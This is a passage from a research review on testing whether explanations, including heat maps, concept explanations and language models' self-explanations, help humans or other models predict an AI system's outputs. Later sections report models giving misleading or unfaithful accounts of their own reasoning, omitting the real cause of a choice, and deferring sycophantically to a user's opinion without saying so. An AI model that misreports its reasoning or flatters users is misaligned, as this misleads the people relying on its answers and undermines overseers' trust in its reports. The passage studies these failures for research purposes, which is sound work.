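∝ means "is proportional to", and the beliefs are scaled to add up to 100% across all the labels. The similarity *s*, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the heat map matches the regions people would highlight for that label. The constant λ controls how quickly belief falls as the match gets worse, and is the only number the researchers had to fit to the data.

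Suppose people think there is a 73% chance that a classifier labelled a photo "toaster" and a 27% chance that it labelled it "quill". They then see a heat map with a similarity of 0.3 to the regions they would highlight for a toaster and 0.7 to those they would highlight for a quill. If λ is 5, the map multiplies the probability of "toaster" by 0.030 and that of "quill" by 0.223. After scaling the results to add up to 100%, the probability of "toaster" falls to 27%.

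Yang and colleagues tested the formula on 89 photos, of which a classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. For each photo, participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had given it, and one of the two was always the true label. Forty-one people did this without heat maps, and their answers supplied the "belief before". Other participants drew the regions they considered important for each label, and their drawings supplied the similarities. The researchers then used the formula to predict the answers of another 46 people, who saw heat maps.

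Without heat maps, people expected the classifier to give the true label 73% of the time. The maps improved their predictions by about 14 percentage points on photos the classifier got wrong, and worsened them by about 3 points on photos it got right. A strange-looking map is a useful warning when the classifier has made a mistake, but classifiers sometimes rely on strange regions and still get the right answer.

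The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual accuracy across the 89 photos, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. This figure overstates the support for the account of how people read maps, because the formula also includes the answers of people who saw the same photos without maps. In a stricter test on photos left out of the fitting, the formula had significantly smaller errors than predictions based on those answers alone, so the comparison with people's own highlighting does seem to capture part of how they read the maps.

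The evidence that people project their own views onto the system is weaker. The photos were easy for people to label, so participants may have chosen the true label because they would have given it themselves, or because they expected a modern classifier to be accurate. Separating these two explanations would require images that people tend to get wrong.

The measured benefit of an explanation also depends on the mix of test items. The classifier had got about two thirds of the photos wrong, and the heat maps improved predictions by 8 points on average. If the same effects held for a classifier that was wrong only 10% of the time, the 14-point gain on its errors and the 3-point loss on its correct answers would make predictions about 1 point worse on average (0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.3). The 3-point loss is an imprecise estimate, but testing people mostly on the classifier's errors can clearly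 make heat maps look more useful than they would be in ordinary use.

Other studies show the same dependence on errors. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps for images and found that the heat maps often had no benefit or even did harm. When the task was about the AI system, such as predicting its output, they usually helped only when the system was wrong. The journal version (2025) concludes that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while differences between explanations had surprisingly little effect. Müller did not exclude studies for small samples or weak methods, so some of the variation may be noise.

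### When an explanation has something to add

These experiments suggest that explanations help most when a system follows a simple rule that people would not have guessed. The husky classifier is the clearest case, because its rule fits in a sentence and people who assumed it relied on the animal's appearance would not have guessed it. An explanation has little to correct when a system already behaves as people expect, and people may not be able to apply a complicated rule even when they can see all of it. Arora and colleagues note that participants in an earlier study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could predict a linear model that used two features of a property but not one that used eight.

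The rule also has to be hard to discover from the outputs alone. A system that answers "no" whenever someone asks whether it is raining has a simple and surprising rule, but people can learn it from a few dozen examples with feedback, which makes an explanation redundant.

This account fits the results, but the experiments were not designed to test it. The tasks differed in many ways besides how simple and surprising the systems' rules were. To separate the effects of simplicity and surprise, researchers would have to build classifiers with known rules and vary each property independently.

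### Whether more faithful explanations help more

If explanations fail because they misdescribe the classifier, more accurate explanations should solve the problem. Developers often use automatic measures of faithfulness to compare heat maps. One measure, deletion, blanks out the pixels that a heat map ranks as most important and records how far the classifier's confidence falls. A large fall suggests that the map found the pixels the classifier relied on.

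Colin and colleagues compared deletion scores with their Utility scores and found that more faithful methods were no more useful to people and, if anything, slightly less useful. On the two tasks where heat maps helped, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch with a wider set of measures. Its 166 participants, mostly computing graduates, saw heat maps for 12 kinds of object and estimated how often a classifier recognised each kind correctly. Their estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation, which tends to highlight edges, and 21.3 with LIME. But guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven automatic measures, and Grad-CAM on two. Participants' trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly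 between the methods.

This study had no group without heat maps, so it can't show that even Grad-CAM helped. Rong and colleagues warn about this design in their survey, because when explanation methods are compared only with each other, one always comes out best, even if none of them helps more than having no explanation.

Real heat-map methods differ in appearance and complexity as well as in faithfulness, and any of these differences could affect how well people predict. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by making their own heat maps. They showed 200 people randomly wandering curves and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to each. Each curve had either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added in one short stretch. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed a heat map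 to find the stretch that mattered.

One group saw heat maps centred on the right stretch of the curve. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the maps so that they overlapped the stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more, with heat maps but no feedback. They could not tell the class from the heat map alone, because it showed where the important stretch was but not whether it held a peak or a valley.

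Average accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct maps, 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Random guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was clearly lower with the 70% and 55% maps than with fully correct ones, but the comparison between the 85% maps and fully correct ones was inconclusive. Faithfulness therefore affects accuracy when it varies enough and everything else stays the same. Earlier studies may have missed this because the methods they compared differed too little in faithfulness, or because the automatic measures did not capture it well.

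Even with fully correct maps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the test curves right, and many of the others stayed close to chance. The simulated AI's rule was simple and nobody could have guessed it in advance, so these two conditions do not guarantee that an explanation will work. As with the fox's ears, the maps showed people where to look, but people had to work out for themselves what mattered there.

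Some participants who predicted well had not worked out the rule, or could not put it into words. When Baer and colleagues asked the 23 successful participants what the AI was looking for, only 12 mentioned the peaks and valleys. Nine described a different pattern, such as the overall trend of the curve, and two reported no pattern. People's sense of their own understanding was also unreliable. In the group with 70% overlap, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were barely better than guessing.

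## Can a language model stand in for the human predictor?

Testing explanations on people is slow and expensive. Even Colin and colleagues, with 1,150 recruits, had only about 30 people in each group. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* that most studies have the resources to compare only a few explanation methods, and that researchers often pick the popular ones. Automated simulatability gives the same kind of prediction test to a language model instead of a person. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 variations of one such test with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, for about $7.

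### How an automated test runs

ConSim tests concept-based explanations of text classifiers. These explanations divide a classifier's internal activity into recurring patterns, called concepts, and describe each one by the words that activate it most strongly. For example, a classifier that sorts short biographies by occupation might have a concept described by "teeth" and "dentistry". The test has three phases:

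1. In the initial phase, the language model reads a description of the task and the possible labels. In some versions it also reads which concepts matter most for each label.
2. In the learning phase, it reads 20 texts with the classifier's outputs. In some versions it also sees which concepts contributed to each output.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's outputs on 20 new texts, without explanations of them.

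The score is the accuracy of these predictions. Baseline versions leave out the explanations. The classifier is wrong on half of the 40 texts.

GPT-4o-mini could sort the texts almost as well as the classifiers could, so it had little need for explanations. Poché and colleagues therefore hid the class names in some versions, replacing "Surgeon" with "Class_0", for example. To predict well, the language model then had to infer what each class was from the examples and explanations. Explanations clearly helped when the names were hidden but made no detectable difference when the real names were shown, and the researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was not using them in that case.

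Poché and colleagues ranked the methods for finding concepts by how often each beat the others under the same conditions. Non-negative matrix factorization came first, while PCA and SVD did worse than no explanation. Two of Google's Gemini models produced similar rankings. However, they acknowledged that they had no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

### Solving the task instead of predicting the classifier

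In September 2026, Poché and mostly different co-authors re-examined the test in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used six datasets and four language models of up to 15 billion parameters, and broadly reproduced the original ranking. They also tested two other kinds of explanation, LIME's word weights and written rationales.

The simplest prompt contained only the task description and the class names, with no examples, outputs or explanations, so the language models had no information about the particular classifier. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

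To see why this is surprising, let *c* be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the predictor gets right, and *e* the share of its errors that the predictor gets right. Because the classifier is wrong on half the items:

score = ½*c* + ½*e*

A predictor that always gives the true label has *c* = 1 and *e* = 0, and scores 0.5. If a predictor scores 0.7, then *e* = 1.4 − *c*. Since *c* can't exceed 1, *e* must be at least 0.4, so the predictor anticipated at least 40% of the classifier's errors. On a test with 10 correct outputs and 10 errors, for example, a score of 0.7 means 14 correct predictions. At most 10 of these can be for the correct outputs, so at least 4 must be for the errors.

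A predictor that knows nothing about the classifier can still predict its errors if it makes the same mistakes. For example, a surgeon's biography that never mentions surgery may look like a physician's to both the predictor and the classifier. Some ground-truth labels may also be wrong, in which case the classifier's "error" is the sensible answer. Balancing correct and incorrect outputs therefore doesn't fully prevent a predictor from scoring well by classifying the texts itself. This could also affect tests on people if the same texts mislead them.

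On IMDB film reviews, the language models' own judgement did not help them predict the classifier. With only the task description, each model gave the true label more than 90% of the time. But across all the prompts, the models matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of reviews, which is about chance.

Adding explanations changed few predictions. Across all four models, any two versions of the prompt led to the same prediction on 77% to 90% of items. For three of the models, concept explanations generally raised scores by only one to three points. Word weights significantly helped only one model, and rationales helped none. Every kind of explanation lowered the average score of the fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B.

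The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. In one test, the language model had to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method's main concept for dentists included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another's included "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", which it presented as evidence against "dentist". The average score was 0.712 with both methods.

Explanations helped most when classes, such as anger and annoyance, were hard to tell apart. This is consistent with language models using explanations only when they can't easily solve the task themselves. Telling the models to reproduce another classifier's output, even where their own answer differed, generally lowered their scores.

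The explanations may have contained little useful information, so these results don't prove that the language models ignored them. People also often gained little from explanations of classifiers, so a small gain doesn't by itself show that a language model is a poor substitute for a person.

### When hidden class names leak

Hiding the class names prevents a language model from answering directly, but it also lets an explanation raise the model's score just by revealing those names. To demonstrate this, the researchers wrote an empty explanation in which each class's only "concept" was its own name. When the predictor could see the real class names, this explanation added no information, and the score was within 0.2 points of the score without explanations. When the names were hidden, the explanation revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon", and the score was 13.8 points higher than with no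 explanation and 2.2 points higher than with the best real method.

The empty explanation contains no information about how the classifier makes decisions. It only reveals what the labels mean, so the predictor can go back to sorting biographies by its own judgement. Real explanations can do the same, because a concept described by "teeth" and "dentistry" reveals which class is the dentists. The best real method's advantage of about 11.6 points over no explanation could therefore be partly or entirely due to this leakage. The same doubt applies to ConSim's original ranking, which included tests with hidden names. Removing the class names from the explanations would not solve the problem, since synonyms and related words also identify the classes.

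*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* makes five recommendations:

- Include extra cases that the target system gets wrong.
- Include an empty explanation that leaks the labels, to check that the ranking doesn't reward leakage.
- Use several language models as predictors, favour the more capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable results, and report the size of effects as well as their statistical significance.
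- Choose new or difficult tasks that a language model can't easily solve from what it already knows.

The language models in this study were small and did not reason step by step before answering. More capable models may be better at following an instruction to imitate a classifier. But they are also better at solving the underlying task, which could make them more likely to use the first shortcut.

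### Comparing automated predictors with people

Chen, Johnson and colleagues ran their comparison before researchers commonly used language models for this purpose. They trained a small machine learning model for each type of explanation and used its accuracy to measure how much useful information the explanation contained. In one task, the model received a case and the target system's output, and had to predict whether the output would rise if a particular feature increased. They also gave cases from this task to 80 online workers, 20 per condition.

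| Explanation | Trained model | People |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM (a separate effect for each feature) | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% |

LIME was well ahead in both columns, although people did far worse with it than the trained model did. Many people learned how to use it, but others did not. The small differences did not carry over from the trained model to people. SHAP was slightly better than no explanation for the model but slightly worse for people.

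In another task, the predictor had to detect whether someone had filled in missing training data with average values. This time, SHAP and GAM were the best explanations for both the trained model and people, and LIME was far behind. The automated test therefore identified the useful explanations in both tasks, even though they differed. It could not predict how well people would do with them. The trained model learned from up to 1,000 examples, while people practised on 15.

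Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, used seven language models in place of the human participants in a study by Celar and Byrne. The study's app judged either whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Participants rated how helpful explanations of the app's outputs were, predicted its outputs on new cases, and rated their confidence. The two best language models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical results. All seven reproduced the prediction results best and the confidence results worst. Even the best models' average answers differed from people's, and the original study may have been in the models' training data.

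The broadest comparison is by Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They adapted five human studies for 14 language models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and checked whether the models ranked explanations in the same order as people. The average rank correlation was 0.65.

In the study closest to a prediction test, people learned to estimate whether someone was over the alcohol limit. Their accuracy was 63.6% after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% after none. Eight of the 14 language models ranked the three conditions in the same order. However, three conditions have only six possible orders, so a random order would match exactly one time in six and correlate positively half the time. The models also probably share many tendencies, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than 14 independent results would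 be. Kenny and colleagues tested the models on invented data with unnamed features because the models had probably already learned the formula for blood alcohol. As a result, the people and the models took slightly different tests.

Kenny and colleagues explain how a language model can get the order right even when its scores are wrong. Two badly calibrated thermometers can still show which of two rooms is warmer if their errors are similar. People scored 63.6% with counterfactual explanations and 59.0% without any, a difference of 4.6 points. If a language model scored 20 points higher than people in both conditions, that difference would stay the same. If it scored 15 points higher with explanations and 22 points higher without them, its scores would be 78.6% and 81.0%, and the order would reverse. A reversal is possible only if the model's errors in the two conditions differ by more than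 the human scores do.

A language model's errors are likely to differ from a person's when the model already knows how to do the task. Kenny and colleagues had this problem with a test based on biographies like those in ConSim. The language models were so accurate without help that explanations could add little, and the researchers left the results out of their main analysis.

Other kinds of experiment also suggest that language models reproduce the direction of an effect better than its size. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), language models took part in an experiment on how AI feedback affects people's judgements of political headlines. Some reproduced the direction of the human results, while others exaggerated or distorted the size of the effects.

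Even when a language model matches people's average results, it may not predict what individuals will answer. Hong and Roth's language model gave the same yes-or-no prediction as their human participants only about 60% of the time. People don't always agree with one another either. When Chen and colleagues asked three people to judge what each explanation implied, their agreement was moderate on one dataset and only fair on another. A fair test therefore compares how closely a language model agrees with people to how closely people agree with each other, as *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* does.

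### How people differ from the language model

A language model has more background knowledge than most participants. For example, it can identify "D.D.S." as a dental degree, so it can use an explanation that would mean nothing to many people. An explanation may also help the model less than it helps people if it supplies information the model already has.

A language model also doesn't have to remember the examples. In ConSim, they stay in the prompt while it makes its predictions, whereas some of Hase and Bansal's participants struggled to remember them. People may also skim a long explanation, get tired or feel overwhelmed, as may have happened to those who saw every chart in the tank game. An automated test could therefore favour long, detailed explanations that few people would finish reading.

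Kenny and colleagues point out that running a language model many times measures how much the model's own answers vary, not how much people vary in expertise or attention. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who worked with an AI agent on the same tasks. The simulated users behaved more alike than the people did, volunteered more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong.

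Researchers can ask a language model to play a particular kind of person, but the results depend heavily on the model. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which different models behaved differently when given the same descriptions of people. Only one model reproduced the expected result that the wording of a choice sways economists less than other people.

Confidence is probably the hardest thing to simulate. The language models in Bombassei De Bona and colleagues' study did worst on it. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations made participants much more confident but hardly more accurate.

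### Automated tests as a first step

These differences matter less if researchers use language models to decide what to test on people. Suppose they have 20 explanation methods and want 30 people in each group. Testing every method against a single control group would take 630 people. If an automated test narrows the list to three, they need only 120.

The main risk of using a language model as the predictor is discarding a method that would have helped people. A low score is good evidence against an explanation only if the predictor needed the explanation to do well and could have used it. The ConSim tests with real class names often failed the first condition, and Llama 3.1 8B may have failed the second. A high score is less risky, because the human study can still show that the method doesn't work.

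Large differences between methods' scores are also more reliable than small ones. Chen, Johnson and colleagues' test would have correctly picked LIME for the first task, but its ranking of the other methods did not predict how well people would do with them. When several methods have similar scores, researchers should choose between them on other grounds or test them all with people.

Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with about 100 runs, which in their data recovered 93.4% of the pairwise comparisons in a language model's own full ranking. More runs make that ranking more stable, but they can't correct it if people would rank the methods differently.

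Language models can also help researchers find faults in a study before anyone takes part. With *UnexpectedParrots*, researchers describe the kinds of people they want, and a language model creates 50 simulated participants to try out the study. The simulated answers are meant to help improve the study materials, so they don't have to replace answers from people.

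## Do explanations of language models make them easier to predict?

Unlike most of the classifiers in earlier tests, language models can explain their answers in ordinary words. These self-explanations may be justifications that the model writes after answering, or step-by-step reasoning that it writes first, often called a chain of thought. The model generates both kinds as it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe what produced the answer.

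In 2023, Chen and colleagues became the first to test free-text self-explanations by counterfactual simulation. On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, GPT-3.5's answers to related questions matched what its explanations implied about 77% of the time. GPT-4's matched 81% of the time when the explanations were step-by-step reasoning and 84% when they were justifications. The study had no baseline without explanations, so it's unclear how much the explanations contributed. More usefully, the study found that when people rated how correct and coherent an explanation was, their ratings were almost unrelated to its precision (how often the model's answers matched what the explanation implied). The correlations were 0.01 and 0.02, although raters' scores correlated with each other's at nearly 0.4. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the model easier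 to predict.

### Predicting answers about similar cases

Mayne and colleagues measured what self-explanations add to a baseline, using much newer models. The target model read a short description, for example of a patient with chest pain, answered a yes-or-no question about it and explained the answer. A predictor then saw a similar case and predicted the target model's answer, both with and without the explanation. The 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven datasets, 1,000 from each. Three datasets were about disease, and the other four covered people's incomes, employees who might leave their company, customers' responses to a bank's marketing, and dilemmas in which a car has to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

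The researchers tested 18 target models from five families and averaged the results of five language models acting as predictors. Explanations improved predictions of all 18 targets, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized gain, the share of prediction errors that explanations removed, ranged from 11% to 37%. The table shows five of the target models. Its last column gives the share of items on which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

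| Target model | Without explanation | With explanation | Gain (points) | Normalized gain | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 6.3 | 18% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28% | 6.4% |

The smallest models wrote the least useful explanations, but there was no clear trend beyond a modest size. Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower normalized gain than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemma 3 4B scored highest. Letting models reason for longer before they answered also made little difference.

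Much of the benefit came from making predictors less likely to wrongly assume that a difference between two cases would change the answer. When the target model gave the same answer to both cases, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without explanations and 20% with them. GPT-5 mini's rate fell from 21% to 13%. An explanation that attributes a diagnosis to chest pain, for example, gives the predictor a reason to ignore a difference in cholesterol. The explanation might also simply make the original answer more memorable, in which case any sensible explanation of that answer would help just as much.

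Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation of its own answer with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped predictors more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalized gain. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Claude listed low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed about a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors correctly anticipated each model's answer from its own explanation, but got it wrong when given the other model's explanation.

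Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack. The advantage is consistent but small. For GPT-5 models, the normalized gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other models, so the other models' explanations provided about 88% of the benefit. In the other model families, they provided more than 90%. The remaining advantage does not have to come from a model observing its own decision. A model that generally treats a short time in a job as a warning sign will probably mention this in its explanations and also apply it to the next employee.

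### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call a self-explanation highly misleading if every predictor that read it made the wrong prediction, and between 5% and 15% of self-explanations met this definition. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so it probably includes some items they would have got wrong anyway.

In one of the clearest cases, a pedestrian dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". A reader would therefore expect it to go straight again if the men and women changed places, but it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

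The dilemmas had the lowest normalized gain of the seven datasets, at 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. Some models' explanations of these choices made predictions worse. Predictors made 30% more errors after reading Gemma 3 12B's explanations, a normalized gain of −30%. The other data give little support for the idea that models' explanations conceal socially sensitive reasons. On the income questions, explanations were more likely to mislead when two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The explanations seemed to be less accurate about how the models weighed relevant facts than about prejudice.

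### When people make the predictions

Mayne and colleagues used only language models as predictors, but Hong and Roth also tested people. Their 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions like those Chen and colleagues had used. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, predicted its answer to a variation of the question, and then predicted again after reading its explanation.

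With explanations, average prediction accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the improvement is only about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which chance could easily produce. Practice may also have contributed, because the round with explanations always came second. The increase in confidence is much larger and harder to dismiss.

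The benefit was small on average and not large for any type of question. Accuracy rose most, from 76% to 82%, when the variation added background facts to the original question. It changed by −2, +1 and 0 points on variations that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama wrote using the same method Chen and colleagues had used to write their test questions.

Participants' written reasons suggest why the explanations rarely helped. Some explanations only confirmed what people already expected, or did not cover the condition that the new question had changed. One participant noted that GPT-4's answer about buying a Boeing 737-800 had depended on all the conditions being met, and could not tell what it would answer now that one had changed. Other explanations stated a fact or rule that applied to the new question. For example, one mentioned a programme that provides free or cheaper school lunches to eligible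 students, and a participant used this to predict GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch.

Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. In one, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded that GPT-4 would consider police work dangerous and abandoned a correct prediction. Hong and Roth picked these cases as illustrations and did not count how often each kind occurred.

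The language models that Hong and Roth used as predictors gained far more from explanations than people did, but partly because they declined to answer less often when given explanations. People had to answer every question, so comparing the two gains overstates how much more the language models learned.

### Which kinds of explanation help

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compared self-explanations, in which a model explains its answer in its own words, with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most affected the answer. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An attribution method altered parts of each passage to identify which ones affected the answer, and a template turned the result into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". Given the explanation and the passage, GPT-5-mini then predicted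 each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
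| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Quoting one influential sentence helped with prediction much more than the model's own justification did. Single words did not help, probably because they lacked context. Having a language model rewrite the attribution as a fluent sentence removed most of its value, so readable explanations are not necessarily informative.

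Step-by-step reasoning did best by a wide margin, but other studies did not find the same. In Hong and Roth's tests with language models, reasoning and justifications were about equally useful. Mayne and colleagues found that the explanations Qwen models wrote for users were more useful than their raw reasoning, which was five times as long. The passages may explain why the studies' results differ, since most of the benefit of Llama's reasoning remained when the predictor used it to predict other models' answers about the same passage.

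The evidence for reasoning was stronger in the study's second test, which trained a smaller model to imitate each target model's answers, either from the answers alone or from answers with explanations. Reasoning was the only kind of explanation that consistently made the imitation more accurate. Nobody has tested these explanations on people.

### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

Yes-or-no questions and short factual answers are a small part of what language models produce. Karvonen and colleagues looked for behaviour to explain in responses to open-ended prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. Their pipeline works in four steps:

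1. The target model responds to each of several thousand prompts 30 times.
2. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and measures how each edit changes the frequency of the behaviour.
4. A separate judge checks how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

Renaming the parameters "max" and "min" had nearly stopped Gemma from misstating a function's range, and further edits showed how specific the cause was. Gemma still made the mistake about 57% of the time with the names "upper" and "lower", and about 20% of the time with "range" and "offset". Showing the function without the surrounding program made no real difference. Adding a comment that explained what each parameter did only reduced the error rate from 87% to 73%. A full investigation costs about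 $1 to $2.

The edits from these investigations became prediction questions. A predictor read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. Karvonen and colleagues used this test to evaluate three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text:

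- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a chosen point in the text.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into separate features, each with a short label.

None of the three tools improved predictions. Karvonen and colleagues measured how often a predictor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen edit that mattered than to one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the conversation alone, and 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812 when given each tool. GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

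The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions identified the cause for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. In one case, a user asked what goals video streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so the predictor attributed Gemma's choice to the channel's fame and predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

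The same kinds of tools have worked well on models that researchers trained to keep a secret. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the secret appears in the activations as a concept that isn't in the prompt. The causes of natural behaviour are usually in the prompt already, among many other things that might have mattered.

Self-explanations did no better than the tools. Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models why they had behaved as they did, and the answers did not help any of five language models predict the Qwen models' behavior. The reasoning a model writes before it answers can also leave out the cause of its choice. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* 30 times out of 30, and its reasoning mentioned the show's popularity. When the show was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it only four times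 out of 30.

### Training models to be easier to predict

If models don't explain themselves well by default, training might improve their explanations. Hase and Potts rewarded models for reasoning that let a second model predict their answers. In their main test, they added a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. The second model read the first model's reasoning and predicted how it would have answered without the cue. To be useful, the reasoning therefore had to mention the cue when it had changed the answer, and not attribute the answer to the cue when it hadn't.

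In one question, a woman had eaten her husband's last donut, and the user suggested that this was fine. Before training, the target model agreed, and its reasoning included the user's opinion but no statement that the opinion had influenced the answer. After training, the model still deferred to the user, but a reader could tell this from its reasoning, which stated that most people would object and then added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." On a set of logic questions, the second model detected 87% of cue-driven answers after training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Across the main experiments, training raised the combined score for detecting real influence and avoiding false alarms by 31 to 48 points.

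The improvement was specific to what the models had practised. When Hase and Potts instead trained models on ordinary related questions, prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets even this gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Training on cues did not help with ordinary questions, nor did training on ordinary questions help with cues. Training on cues also raised the score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one.

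Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B on the much more varied results of their own investigations. They showed each model its own conversations and trained it to answer whether a given edit would change its behaviour. Both models improved on new investigations, on conversations from an automated tool that tests models for risky behaviour, and on planted cues, which had not been part of the training. On the new investigations, they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation.

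Progress on cues differed between the models. The trained Qwen3-8B detected 82% of the cases where a user's opinion had changed its answer, with a 9% false-alarm rate. The larger model became better at ranking likely cases above unlikely ones, but it still answered "no" so often that it detected only 11%.

Training the same models to explain their behaviour in their own words raised the larger model's accuracy at attributing its answers to cues from 59% to 68%, but did not improve the smaller model's. On the new investigations, the trained explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The models had learned to name specific causes confidently, but those causes were often wrong.

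Karvonen and colleagues also looked for the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues had reported. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and on data about each other. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself, so in this experiment neither had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because Mayne and colleagues compared explanations and Karvonen and colleagues compared trained predictors, but they leave it unclear whether models have self-knowledge.

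### Why the results differ

The table compares the tests of self-explanations from models that weren't specially trained to explain themselves. In each test, the baseline is what the predictor saw without the explanation.

| Study | What the predictor had to predict | Predictor | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Answer about a similar case | Five language models | First case and answer | 3.8 to 10.8 points |
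| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | Answer to another question about a passage | GPT-5-mini | Passage, first question and answer | 2.8 to 24.0 points |
| Hase and Potts | Answer to a related question (two datasets) | Qwen3-235B | First question and answer | 1.5 points |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes unexpected behaviour | Five language models | Whole conversation | None |
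| Hong and Roth | Answer to a varied question | 28 people | First question and answer | 2.0 points |

Whether an explanation helps probably depends most on the task. A model that judges patients weighs a short list of facts, so an explanation that names the important ones applies directly to the next patient. In an open-ended conversation, almost any word could have influenced the response, and the explanation has to identify the right one. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this difference may explain why their results are less positive than those of Mayne and colleagues.

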